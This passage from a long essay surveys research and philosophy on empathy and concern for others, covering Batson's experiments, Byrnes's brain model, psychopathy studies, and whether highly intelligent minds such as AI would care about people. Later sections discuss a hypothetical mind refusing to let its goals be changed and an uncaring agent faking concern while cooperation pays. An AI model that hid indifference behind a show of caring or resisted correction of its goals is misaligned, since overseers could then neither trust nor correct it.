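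To raise or lower empathy, Batson and his colleagues showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different. To vary how easy it was to escape, they told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy, however much empathy they feel. If they want Elaine to be all right, they should help whether or not leaving is easy, because leaving would not help her. The table shows the share of students who agreed to take the shocks, with 11 students in each group.

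| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Only the low-empathy students tended to leave when they could, as egoism predicts. Among students free to leave, 10 of the 11 with high empathy volunteered to help, compared with 2 of the 11 with low empathy. If empathy made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments. All the students had seen the same recording, so the ones who helped differed from the ones who left in how much Elaine's pain mattered to them, not in how much they knew about it.

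Further experiments found the same pattern, with one exception. When the researchers said that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt a lot of empathy mostly helped only if they could not easily leave. This shows that their concern was limited, but it could still have been real, since a person can want someone else to be well and want even more not to suffer themselves.

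Critics replied that students who felt for Elaine might expect to remember her and go on feeling bad after they left the room, so helping would be the only way to get relief. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget easily.

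Another possibility is that people who feel empathy are more afraid of what others will think if they refuse to help. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from a lonely first-year student, Janet, and could offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they declined, and others believed that both Janet and the experimenter would find out. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time in both conditions. The Encyclopedia points out that students who expected secrecy may still have believed God would know, and that nobody has ruled out a fear of divine punishment.

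Cialdini and colleagues (1997) made a different objection, that people help those with whom they feel "oneness". If the boundary between self and other blurs, helping the other would be a way of helping oneself. The researchers measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how much they would use "we" to describe themselves and the other person. The Encyclopedia replies that such answers show that people feel close or similar to someone, not that they believe they are that person. People who say "we" about a friend still don't expect to feel the friend's pain.

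Some motives for helping are neither selfish nor altruistic. A person may help because a moral principle or social norm requires it, and may want to follow it for its own sake. Experiments designed to rule out selfish motives do not rule out this one. Batson concluded that there was no clear evidence whether people act on principle as an ultimate goal.

The experiments were also small by current standards. The link between empathy and helping held up in a 2018 online study of 680 people, but experiments with money give mixed results. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people who had done an exercise to raise empathy gave a visibly suffering recipient more than 70 percent of their money, when an even split would have been normal. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* used a standard perspective-taking exercise before a dictator game and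 found no effect. The results may differ because empathic concern is a response to need, and many dictator games give no sign that the recipient needs help. But need can't be the whole explanation, because *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* found in three experiments with 1,188 people that raising empathy did not make participants better at learning, by trial and error, how to benefit real people in need.

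Research on small children suggests that the wish to help does not depend on sophisticated reasoning. Eighteen-month-olds will cross a room, unasked, to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if it means leaving a new toy. Rewarding them may make them less willing to help. The Encyclopedia cautions that adults may have praised the children for helping in the past, and that these studies control for selfish motives less carefully than Batson's did. At that age, though, children are unlikely to be helping to improve their reputations.

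### Choosing whether to feel

Batson's researchers induced empathy by controlling what people read and imagined. Outside the laboratory, people have some control over these things themselves. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that empathy is motivated, meaning that people have reasons to seek it out or avoid it. A nurse may keep her distance from a dying patient because she has eleven others to look after, and a soldier may keep his from a prisoner because pity would make his job harder. A man who wants to make a friend has a reason to seek empathy out.

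Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, in *Empathy is hard work*, tested whether people avoid empathy even when it costs them no money and requires nothing of them afterwards. Participants repeatedly chose between a situation that called for empathy and one that called for something else. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, they tended to avoid empathy, which the researchers attribute to the mental effort it takes. Cameron, Inzlicht and Cunningham argue in the essay *Does empathy have limits* that many supposed limits of empathy, such as people's weak response to distant strangers, result from trade-offs between goals and are not built into empathy itself.

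Other research suggests that people empathise by default. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, pooled experiments in which participants received various instructions before reading about someone in distress. Telling people to stay objective lowered their concern, but telling them to imagine the person's feelings did not reliably raise it above that of people given no instructions, apparently because most participants were already doing so. The "low empathy" group in those of Batson's experiments that used such instructions may therefore have been holding back a normal response.

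The two findings are compatible, because people may respond to suffering in front of them and still prefer not to go looking for more. Cameron and colleagues studied choices people make before they encounter suffering, as when someone sees a charity worker ahead and crosses the street.

Motivated empathy explains much of why a person is kind on one occasion and indifferent on another. It can't explain where concern comes from, because anyone who chooses to pay attention to a sick friend already has a motive. That motive might be concern for the friend or a wish to look like a good friend.

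### How a brain could come to value someone else's feelings

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed a detailed mechanism for how concern for others arises in the human brain. He set it out in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, extended it in two essays in November 2025, and revised the preprint in May 2026. He came to the subject by asking how to make an artificial mind care about people.

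Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns about the world from experience. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply innate rewards. These rewards make pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and they train the learning part to want things.

This division creates what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. Some pattern of cells in his cortex represents the insult and ought to trigger an innate reaction. But the pattern came from his experience of Rita, politics and English, so his genes can't have specified which cells to connect to the reaction. A learning process could make the connection only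 if something else in the brain signalled when an insult had occurred. The same problem applies to the thought that a friend is unhappy.

Byrnes's solution has four parts. The first is a set of crude innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and a human way of walking, just as the brainstem may respond to anything that scuttles like a spider. These detectors switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

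Byrnes next describes what he calls short-term predictors, which learn which thoughts tend to come just before an innate reaction and can then trigger the reaction themselves. This is why the words "there's a spider behind you" can make someone jump. In the same way, a text message can trigger the signal for another person when nobody else is in the room.

The third ingredient is involuntary attention, combined with control over when learning happens. Suppose a woman is daydreaming about a holiday when a spider runs across the floor. If her brain linked fear to whatever she was already thinking about, she would learn to fear holidays. Instead, the spider seizes her attention, and she learns while she is thinking about the spider.

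The last ingredient allows the brain to register what someone else is feeling. The signal for another person briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. The part of the cortex that represents feelings then represents those that fit the person one is looking at. A predictor that has learned to recognise one's own displeasure responds to the idea of the other person's displeasure. Because the signal for another person is active at the same time, the innate circuits can treat the displeasure as the other person's.

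This "transient empathetic simulation" lasts a fraction of a second and takes no effort, so it differs from empathy in the ordinary sense. It also does not imply goodwill, since envy and gloating, like compassion, require a sense of what the other person feels.

### A friend fails a driving test

In an example of the proposal, Maya is enjoying a bowl of soup and thinking about football when her friend Tom walks in, having just failed his driving test. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and footsteps, and her attention jumps from football to Tom. For a moment, she also stops attending to the pleasant warmth of the soup. Tom's shoulders are slumped and he says he failed, so disappointment is the feeling that best fits what she sees and hears. A predictor that learned from Maya's own disappointments then signals displeasure to her hypothalamus or brainstem, and the signal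 for another person marks that displeasure as Tom's.

Byrnes proposes that what happens next depends on a "compassion/spite circuit" with two settings. One is a friend-or-enemy value, positive for someone who feels like a friend and negative for someone who feels like an enemy. The other is physiological arousal, a momentary surge of alertness that reflects how important the encounter feels. In the simplest version, the brain multiplies these two values by the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure to produce a reward or a punishment.

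Suppose, for illustration, that Tom's displeasure is −0.8, Maya's friendship with him is +1 and her arousal is 0.5. Multiplying these gives −0.4, so Tom's disappointment feels bad to Maya and the idea of cheering him up feels good. If she hated Tom, the friendship value would be −1 and the result +0.4, and she would enjoy his disappointment. If he were a stranger who hardly caught her attention, with an arousal of 0.05, the result would be −0.04 and she would barely react.

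Maya offers to practise parking with Tom at the weekend, and he looks up and smiles at her. He is pleased and thinking about her, and eye contact has raised her arousal. The circuit produces a strong reward, and she learns to want something slightly different: for Tom to be pleased with her. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes names the four kinds of reward that result.

| | Other person is not thinking about you | Other person is thinking about you |
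|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

### Sympathy and approval

Of the four, only sympathy reward corresponds to empathic concern. Under Byrnes's definitions, a reward is a brain signal that shapes what a person wants, and the wants it creates are about other things. For example, innate rewards explain why people want food, but a hungry person wants the food rather than a signal in the hypothalamus. Similarly, Maya wants Tom to feel better, and she need not be thinking about her own feelings. This is a possible reply to the egoist objection that she helps him to get a reward for herself.

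Sympathy reward extends to people who are not present, because predictors of suffering can set off the innate reaction even when the suffering is out of sight. Closing one's eyes to suffering therefore doesn't stop it from feeling bad, just as it doesn't make a spider stop mattering, and the thought of an unhappy friend in another city feels bad too.

The same reward also gives people a reason to look away. Maya could ease her discomfort by helping Tom, but also by changing the subject, deciding that he hadn't practised enough to deserve sympathy, or persuading herself that he wasn't really upset. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, which fits the avoidance that Cameron and colleagues found. He thinks people don't always look away partly because of approval reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate. Anxiety also keeps attention on a problem, and love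 and a general interest in other people work against avoidance too.

Approval reward can therefore keep people helping when sympathy alone would let them escape, but it is not a wish for anyone's welfare. Someone driven mainly by approval might be generous in front of others and neglect a friend who would never find out. Byrnes notes that some people seem to care much more about being liked than about others' happiness, although he attributes both motives to one circuit. He suggests that the balance depends on when the circuit fires. In a person who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact, it will fire mostly when others are thinking about them, so they will learn to want approval.

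### How much of this anyone has tested

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his proposal. He regards the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as solid. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of others' feelings, which were newer ideas. He calls the compassion/spite circuit and the other specific instincts much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

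Nobody has identified the cells that would make up the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the signal for another person comes from a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and that friend and enemy are represented by two groups of cells somewhere in the medial hypothalamus that inhibit each other. He proposes finding a brainstem detector for faces, tracing which cells it connects to, and studying those one at a time. A complete map of a mouse's brain connections would also help.

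The theory's main support so far is that it fits everyday experience, which is weak evidence because Byrnes built it to do so. A better test is his tentative prediction, which he says he has not checked, that people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, are driven more by status than by compassion. If arousal multiplies sympathy, these people should also tend to feel less concern. The near-zero correlation between boldness and empathic concern in Burghart and colleagues' community sample does not support this, but boldness is only a rough stand-in for low arousal, and a questionnaire cannot detect reactions that last a fraction of a second.

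The theory fits the finding that some psychopathic people respond to another's pain when a researcher tells them to imagine it, because the circuit cannot fire unless the person is paying attention to the pain. But several other theories also explain this finding.

### Why such a mechanism would evolve

A mechanism that makes an animal use its food and energy to help others needs an explanation, since animals that kept these for themselves might be expected to leave more offspring. The usual explanations are parental care, kinship and reciprocity.

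The kinship explanation is the easiest to state exactly. An animal's relatives carry some of the same genes, so a gene that causes helping can spread through the relatives it helps. According to a rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, this happens when r × B is greater than C, where r is how closely the two animals are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the loss to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. For first cousins r is one eighth, so the benefit must be more than eight times the loss.

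Parental care is the strongest case, because a young mammal cannot survive without it. Preston and de Waal list responsiveness between mother and infant among the main advantages of an emotional link between individuals. A mother who finds her infant's crying hard to bear will feed and protect it without working out what it needs to survive. Preston and de Waal also list group alarm, in which one animal's fear spreads to others before they have seen the predator, and predicting what competitors will do. These two advantages would favour catching or reading others' feelings, but not necessarily caring about them.

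Reciprocity can favour helping between unrelated animals, just as it can favour cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Millidge describes the standard account, in which animals that return favours can form coalitions and keep selfish individuals out. As in that game, a selfish animal that plans ahead could return favours without caring about its partners, though an animal that cares about its allies can be a reliable partner without calculating the benefits.

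None of these explanations implies that concern is selfish. De Waal distinguishes a behaviour's ultimate cause, the benefit that led natural selection to favour it, from its proximate cause, whatever triggers it in the animal. A mother may be spreading her genes when she comforts her child, but that is not her motive.

Evolution would also favour selective concern, because helping a rival puts the helper at a disadvantage. Byrnes points out that complex social animals generally have inborn ways of helping and attacking each other. He argues that if these fixed behaviours were advantageous, more flexible ones would be too, such as learning how to make a particular companion feel better. In one study he cites, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they had friendly relations with. He could not find evidence that rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike, so rats may have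 a version of the circuit that produces compassion without spite.

### Whether a stronger learner would care anyway

If concern depends on an evolved mechanism, a mind without that mechanism could grow more intelligent indefinitely and never begin to care about others. Millidge argues instead that the basic form of empathy is a by-product of the way mammals learn, and that evolution then strengthens it in some situations and suppresses it in others.

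Millidge argues that a brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn to estimate rewards for new ones. It will give similar estimates to situations it represents similarly. A brain that learns efficiently will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in overlapping ways, because storing separate versions of every idea would take about twice the space and twice the experience. It should then treat her pain as somewhat bad too. Millidge predicts more empathy for those who resemble oneself, as people do show, and suggests that empathy may grow as the learner becomes more powerful. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* similarly argues that humans model their own emotions and other people's with the same circuits.

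Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover would not last. A child who likes tofu might expect to like feta because the two look alike, but only until the first bite. Adults form separate opinions of the two foods. "I am eating" and "Ahmed is eating" differ at least as much, because only one of them fills my stomach. A brain that learns from its own rewards will therefore stop valuing Ahmed's meal.

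This could happen quickly. Suppose a toddler's brain assigns a value of 1 to being hugged and, through spillover, 0.5 to seeing her sister hugged. Her sister's hug gives her no warm touch, so its actual reward is 0. If her brain corrects a fifth of the error each time, the value falls to 0.4 after one hug and to about 0.05 after ten. A learner that could not tell the two situations apart would predict reward less accurately. If both happened equally often, its best single estimate for both would be 0.5, and the spillover would be permanent.

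On this reasoning, greater ability makes accidental concern less likely, because a stronger learner is better at telling itself apart from others. Millidge partly concedes this, saying that more powerful learners may also draw finer distinctions. He also accepts that understanding other minds requires no empathy. His example is AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoner that already knows how much it values every outcome and so never has to estimate rewards. It could predict exactly how much its actions would hurt someone without caring.

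Byrnes agrees that the ideas of one's own pain and another's overlap, and his theory relies on this, but he does not think the overlap is enough to motivate anyone. In his model, the predictor that responds to others' feelings learns only while a person is attending to their own body, which protects it from the correction that removes ordinary spillover. If Millidge needs something similar to keep concern from fading, they would disagree only about what that special mechanism is.

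A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested another way concern could arise without special circuits. Children depend on the people around them, so other people's happiness predicts their own, and being nice usually still benefits them as adults. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits when circumstances change. He had learned as a boy that driving a car was dangerous and forbidden, but began driving without a second thought when he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for not caring much about their parents' happiness, even while it is still in their interest to care. A person who is nice because it benefits them should also stop when it no longer does, but Batson's high-empathy students still helped Elaine when they could have walked away.

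The evidence on intelligence also counts somewhat against Millidge's suggestion that empathy grows with capacity. If concern arose simply from learning well, more intelligent people should be noticeably more caring, but agreeableness is almost uncorrelated with intelligence, and the results for compassion are weak and inconsistent. However, people may differ too little in ability to test the idea, and they presumably all share whatever innate mechanism humans have for concern.

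The perception-action model is compatible with concern arising through learning or through special circuits, since a brain could link its own states to others' in either way. Batson's experiments also don't establish where concern comes from, and accounts of motivated empathy require an existing motive for attending to others.

Once a person has some concern for others, reasoning might still change how far it extends. Law and colleagues (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 similar members of the general public. The effective altruists tended to be stronger in reasoning and the organ donors in empathy. Both abilities independently predicted how fairly and effectively people helped others in laboratory tasks. The study can't show that reasoning caused the difference.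 Most people who reason well do not become effective altruists, so the participants may have differed in what they already cared about.

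## Philosophical arguments about reason and caring

The effective altruists who did well on reasoning tests may have cared about strangers before they reasoned about how to help them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether caring has to come first. Some think reasoning can only serve what a person already wants, and others think it can lead someone to start caring. Their arguments are meant to apply to every possible mind, including minds no psychologist has tested.

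### What reason can do

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) held that reason alone cannot motivate anyone. He called it the "slave of the passions", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* lists among the theses he is best known for. Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning. One works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and the other infers causes and effects from experience. A doctor uses both to calculate which dose of a drug will cure a patient and which will kill him, but in Hume's view neither makes her want him to live.

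1. People act only if they want something. Beliefs alone don't move them.
2. Reasoning produces beliefs about how ideas are related and about what causes what.
3. These beliefs can create a new want only by showing how to satisfy an old one. A sick man who wants to recover comes to want a pill when he learns that it works.
4. Concern for others is wanting their welfare for its own sake, so it is not a means of satisfying some other want.
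5. Therefore a person could reason perfectly and still not care about anyone.

Moral rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine sets out a modern version from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem*. Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes checking whether one's wants fit together under general principles, and dropping or adding wants until they do. Smith's view implies this argument about concern:

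1. To judge that an act is right is to judge that there is a reason to do it.
2. A person has a reason to do something if they would want to do it if they were fully rational.
3. Fully rational people would all want the same things to happen in any given situation.
4. One of the things they would all want is for other people not to suffer.
5. Therefore a fully rational person would be moved by other people's interests, and anyone who isn't has gone wrong somewhere.

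The two sides disagree most about whether fully rational people would come to want the same things. Suppose one man cares most about his daughter and another about his stamp collection, and both think carefully until their wants are consistent. A Humean expects that they will still want different things. Smith admits that agreement isn't guaranteed, but is hopeful because people have come to agree about slavery, women's rights and democracy. Zarpentine doubts that reasoning produced this agreement, and quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that people had changed because sad stories moved them. Zarpentine also points out that Smith can't define a fully rational person as someone with true beliefs about what is worth wanting, because Smith uses full rationality to explain which of those beliefs are true.

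Neither argument is about IQ, because intelligence tests don't measure whether people's wants are consistent or justified. A rationalist can accept that a callous physicist has an IQ of 150 and still say that she is not fully rational. Rationalism implies that an ideal reasoner would care about others, but it doesn't clearly imply anything about how caring clever people are.

### Are psychopaths irrational?

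Psychopaths seem to reason well without caring about others, which Hume's view allows and Smith's does not. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly describes how the philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopaths as evidence against rationalism in 2002. Nichols relied on Blair's finding that psychopathic people have trouble telling harmful acts from breaches of convention. Very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can make this distinction, so it can't require much reasoning. Psychopaths appear to reason normally but react weakly to other people's suffering. Nichols concluded that moral judgement depends on such emotional reactions.

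Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, replied that psychopaths do not reason normally about what to do. They are impulsive, overrate their abilities and often fail to change course after bad results. This makes it harder for them to choose effective means, foresee consequences or apply Kant's test, which asks whether one could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle. She concluded that rationalists can explain psychopaths' immorality as well as their opponents can.

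Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism*, also concluded that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. One case in this debate, from the psychologist Robert Hare, involves a man who wanted to buy beer on his way to a party but realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant and risking years in prison to avoid the walk. Kennett argues that a rational agent can ask whether a desire is a good reason to act, and can hold back if it isn't. She thinks psychopaths are very limited in both abilities.

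These replies explain why many psychopathic prisoners live badly, but they are less convincing about why those prisoners don't care about others. On the Psychopathy Checklist, imprudence falls mainly under the impulsive and antisocial half, not the half that includes callousness. A callous person who saves for retirement and never breaks the law has none of the faults that Maibom and Kennett describe, and plenty of reckless people love their families. Wonderly notes that psychopaths' moral deficits seem far more severe than their general deficits in reasoning, which is hard to explain if the reasoning deficits cause the moral ones.

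Kennett cites child development as evidence of a link. Children usually begin to reflect on their desires and control themselves at about the age when they start to distinguish moral rules from conventions. But children acquire many abilities in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that either of these two depends on the other.

*On Rational Amoralists* (Zavaliy, 2012) argues that calling amoral people irrational is either false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants, the charge is false of a prudent, callous person. If it means failing to respond to moral reasons, rationalists have assumed what they set out to prove.

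In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) offers rationalists a different defence, that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons. Kennett makes a related point about Kant, who thought people need moral feeling to be receptive to reason. On this view, a psychopath's emotional deficit is itself a deficit in practical reason. This may save rationalism, but it also means someone could excel at mathematics and planning and still lack the part of reason that responds to other people.

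### Do psychopaths judge differently?

Nichols and his critics both assumed that psychopaths make abnormal moral judgements, and the evidence for that has weakened. In 1995, Blair published the first study to test psychopaths on the distinction between moral rules and conventions, comparing 10 psychopaths with 10 other people. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired* (Larsen, 2020) reports that Blair could not fully replicate the result, and that later studies found that psychopathic people can make the distinction. By 2019, other papers had cited the original study 1,723 times, and Blair's two follow-ups 346 and 163 times.

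The 2018 meta-analysis of moral judgement by Marshall and colleagues covered two other kinds of test. In sacrificial dilemmas, people say whether they would harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram that would kill five people. Tests of moral reasoning, based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, are scored on the reasons people give. In one, a man's wife will die without a drug he can get only by stealing. Someone who thinks mainly about whether he will go to prison scores lower than someone who weighs the value of a life against the value of law.

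| Studies | Correlation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement |
|---|---|
| All | .14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | .16 |
| Moral reasoning | .10 (not significant) |
| Published | .18 |
| Unpublished | .03 (not significant) |

A correlation of .14 explains about 2 percent of the variation in moral judgement. Published studies found a stronger correlation than unpublished ones, which suggests that this estimate may be too high, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

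Even the result for dilemmas may not reflect a moral deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the psychopathic answer, but some moral philosophers defend that answer on principle. Still, most people distrust those who act on it. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. About three-quarters said one should not push a man to his death to save several others, and 70 to 80 percent said they would trust a roommate less for doing it.

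If emotional deficits made psychopaths more willing to sacrifice someone, the effect should be clearest in dilemmas that involve direct physical harm, such as pushing a man. In those dilemmas, the correlation between psychopathy and willingness to sacrifice was .06 and not significant. In dilemmas with only an impersonal action, such as pulling a switch, it was .09.

Marshall and colleagues found a stronger link in a separate analysis of about 4,300 people, who rated how much different considerations matter to their moral judgements. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (−.26) and fairness (−.17), but about the same weight to loyalty (−.07, not significant). The harm rating comes closest to measuring concern, and its link with psychopathy is also modest.

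If psychopaths judge much as others do, Nichols loses his evidence that weak emotions impair moral judgement. But rationalists must then explain people who judge that an act is wrong and do it anyway without apparent conflict. Smith's view implies that anyone who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. He replies that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements, and that by "wrong" they mean only what other people call wrong. Wonderly points out that settling the dispute requires a test of moral judgement that doesn't already assume the person is or isn't motivated.

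Larsen, who later led the review in which 89 percent of empathy results were null, thinks researchers have tested the wrong prediction. Many theories imply that psychopaths have no emotions and so cannot make moral judgements at all. Larsen suggests that at least some psychopathic people have the usual emotions but feel them more weakly, as a short-sighted person has blurred vision but is not blind. Someone who feels slightly bad about bullying can still tell that it is wrong, so he will agree with others about whether an act is wrong and differ only in how wrong he thinks it is. If Larsen is right, we should expect the small differences that Marshall and colleagues found.

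Larsen's reading is plausible but hard to test. If all of a person's moral feelings are equally weak, he will rank murder as worse than theft and theft as worse than queue-jumping, as other people do. Larsen proposes asking where people draw the line between acts that are merely wrong and acts that the law should forbid, since psychopaths might class more acts as merely wrong. Nobody had tested differences of degree directly when he wrote. Normal answers also fit other explanations, such as Marshall and colleagues' suggestion that psychopathic people have learned which answers society considers right.

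A later study, *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, found larger differences by using a more precise method. In an ordinary dilemma, a person may choose to push the man because they want to save five lives, because they don't mind breaking the rule against killing, or because they generally prefer acting to doing nothing. The study measured these three tendencies separately in 443 people. A passage from the paper, quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, describes "substantial deviations" in the judgements of people with stronger psychopathic traits, particularly in how far they followed moral norms. These people may know the rules as well as anyone but give them less weight.

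### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the question beyond humans in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant mind could therefore want above all to relieve suffering, collect stamps or cause pain. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to understand a complicated goal.

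Bostrom's thesis fits well with Hume's view but does not depend on it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, a narrower ability than Smith's full rationality. A rationalist can therefore accept the thesis and still hold that a highly intelligent agent with cruel goals is irrational.

As Bostrom states it, the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It implies that a highly intelligent mind could lack concern for others, but not that such minds are likely.

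Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would still be true if 999 of every 1,000 highly intelligent minds cared about others because of how they had come to exist. Native language is orthogonal to intelligence in the same sense, since a person of almost any intelligence could have almost any native language. But a child raised by Portuguese speakers in Lisbon will almost certainly speak Portuguese, so predicting a child's language requires knowing how the child grew up.

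Some writers defend the stronger claim that a highly capable mind would probably not care about others unless its designers knew how to make it care. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, argues that a mind can be extremely effective in an enormous number of ways, few of them like the human way. This argument needs a further premise about how minds come to exist, because counting the possibilities does not show how probable each one is.

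The claim that people can be highly intelligent without concern for others is well supported, since a large country probably has thousands of highly psychopathic people with IQs above 130. But these people cover only a small part of the range of minds Bostrom has in mind, because all humans share many goals, such as avoiding hunger. Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would have to care about others.

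### Understanding suffering

One argument that intelligence leads to concern for others is that nobody fully understands suffering without being moved by it. On this view, knowing what pain is requires knowing how bad it feels, which includes feeling an urge to make it stop. Someone who knows that a burn hurts but has no wish to relieve it would know a fact about burns without understanding pain. A more intelligent mind would understand suffering better, and so would care more.

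Law and philosophy offer some support for the idea that a person can know something is wrong in more than one way. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible* describes how many jurisdictions excuse defendants whose mental disorder leaves them unable to appreciate that an act is wrong, even if they know that it is. The philosopher Gary Watson argues that psychopaths lack a similar ability. When a victim tells a psychopath to stop, he may have practical reasons to give in to the pressure, but he does not see the demand as a reason in itself. Hare quotes a rapist who said that his victims were frightened but that he didn't really understand it, because he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant.

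The kind of understanding that makes a mind effective does not seem to include being moved by others' suffering. A torturer uses his knowledge of how bad pain feels to hurt people, and that knowledge does not make him want to stop. Psychopathic prisoners in brain scanners responded strongly when they imagined their own pain, so ignorance of what pain is like does not explain their weak response to other people's pain. One could define full understanding to include being moved, but one would then have to show that intelligence produces this kind of understanding rather than the kind that helps with prediction and planning.

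The website essay gives a parallel example about wants, in which a mind's only goal is to make as many titanium cubes as possible. This mind could correctly predict that changing itself to pursue happiness would make it happy, and that it would never want to change back. It would still refuse, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. Likewise, people would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even though they understand that they would be glad afterwards. A mind can therefore understand a motive accurately without having it.

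A thought experiment by the philosopher Jesse Prinz also counts against the argument, although Prinz agrees that moral understanding requires feeling. Mary, who has grown up alone with no moral feelings, reads the great works of moral philosophy. According to Prinz, she learns what the theories say but does not yet believe that anything is wrong. Reading more, or more cleverly, would not help her. If Prinz is right, intelligence alone would not produce moral understanding.

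The philosopher Peter Railton argues that an artificial agent could learn to respond to ethical considerations without feeling anything. It would learn to predict what people do by watching them, which would push it to build models of their goals and beliefs. It could use those models to imagine how its actions would affect them. To act well, it would also have to give their goals weight for their own sake when comparing its options.

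Railton's account separates concern from shared feeling, and so from the idea that one must feel suffering to understand it. It also shows that caring about other people's goals requires something beyond understanding them. Predicting people gives an agent models of what they want, but a con artist needs the same models. Railton suggests that human infants begin with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, which experience then refines. If so, children learn ethics partly because they start out disposed to trust and cooperate with others, and a different kind of learner might not.

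### The benefits of cooperation

A different argument is that caring about others serves an agent's own interests. An agent that lies and cheats gets a bad reputation and loses opportunities to trade and work with others, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would treat others fairly. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma support part of this argument, since groups with higher intelligence test scores learned to cooperate almost all the time when there was enough to gain.

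Railton's deeper version of the argument starts from the view that human intelligence is largely social, because people learn most of what they know from others. An infant who trusted nobody until they had proved reliable would never learn whom to trust. At age two, human children and chimpanzees solve problems about equally well on their own, but the children also spontaneously team up on shared tasks and share what they gain, which Railton says even adult chimpanzees do not do. He thinks this cooperation explains how humans could develop languages and cultures, and came to greatly outnumber chimpanzees.

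Railton accepts that manipulative individuals can be intelligent and successful. He argues that they exploit communities that others have built, and that building and maintaining a community takes more than the ability to exploit one. No known human community consists mostly of people who play trust games purely for their own gain. He also cites the attention and self-control problems of psychopaths as evidence that a lack of ethical responsiveness damages general intelligence. That evidence is weak, since pooled studies find a correlation of only about −.07 between psychopathy and IQ.

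The main problem is that cooperation for the sake of its benefits lasts only as long as the benefits do. The website essay gives the example of chess players, who protect their pawns when it helps them win and would probably play worse if they became attached to the pawns. A self-interested agent can treat its partners well for the same reason and sacrifice them when that benefits it more. The essay makes a similar point about curiosity. Humans investigate new things partly because they enjoy it, but a mind could investigate just as well by estimating how useful the information would be.

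The argument from cooperation also leaves out anyone with nothing to offer. A person who is nice only because it benefits them has no reason to help an animal, or a dying stranger who cannot return the favour. Concern matters most in these cases. Railton speculates that even superintelligent machines would find humans more valuable as partners than as servants. This might be true while humans contribute something that machines need, but it gives machines no reason to treat humans well after that.

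Railton could reply that a disposition to cooperate works better when it doesn't depend on calculation. People prefer partners who won't betray them when an opportunity arises, and they are often good at spotting those who would. Evolution, or a community choosing its members, might therefore favour agents who really care. But for an agent that doesn't already care, this gives a reason to seem caring, and a reason to become caring only if pretending is too difficult or too likely to fail.

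### Discovering moral truths

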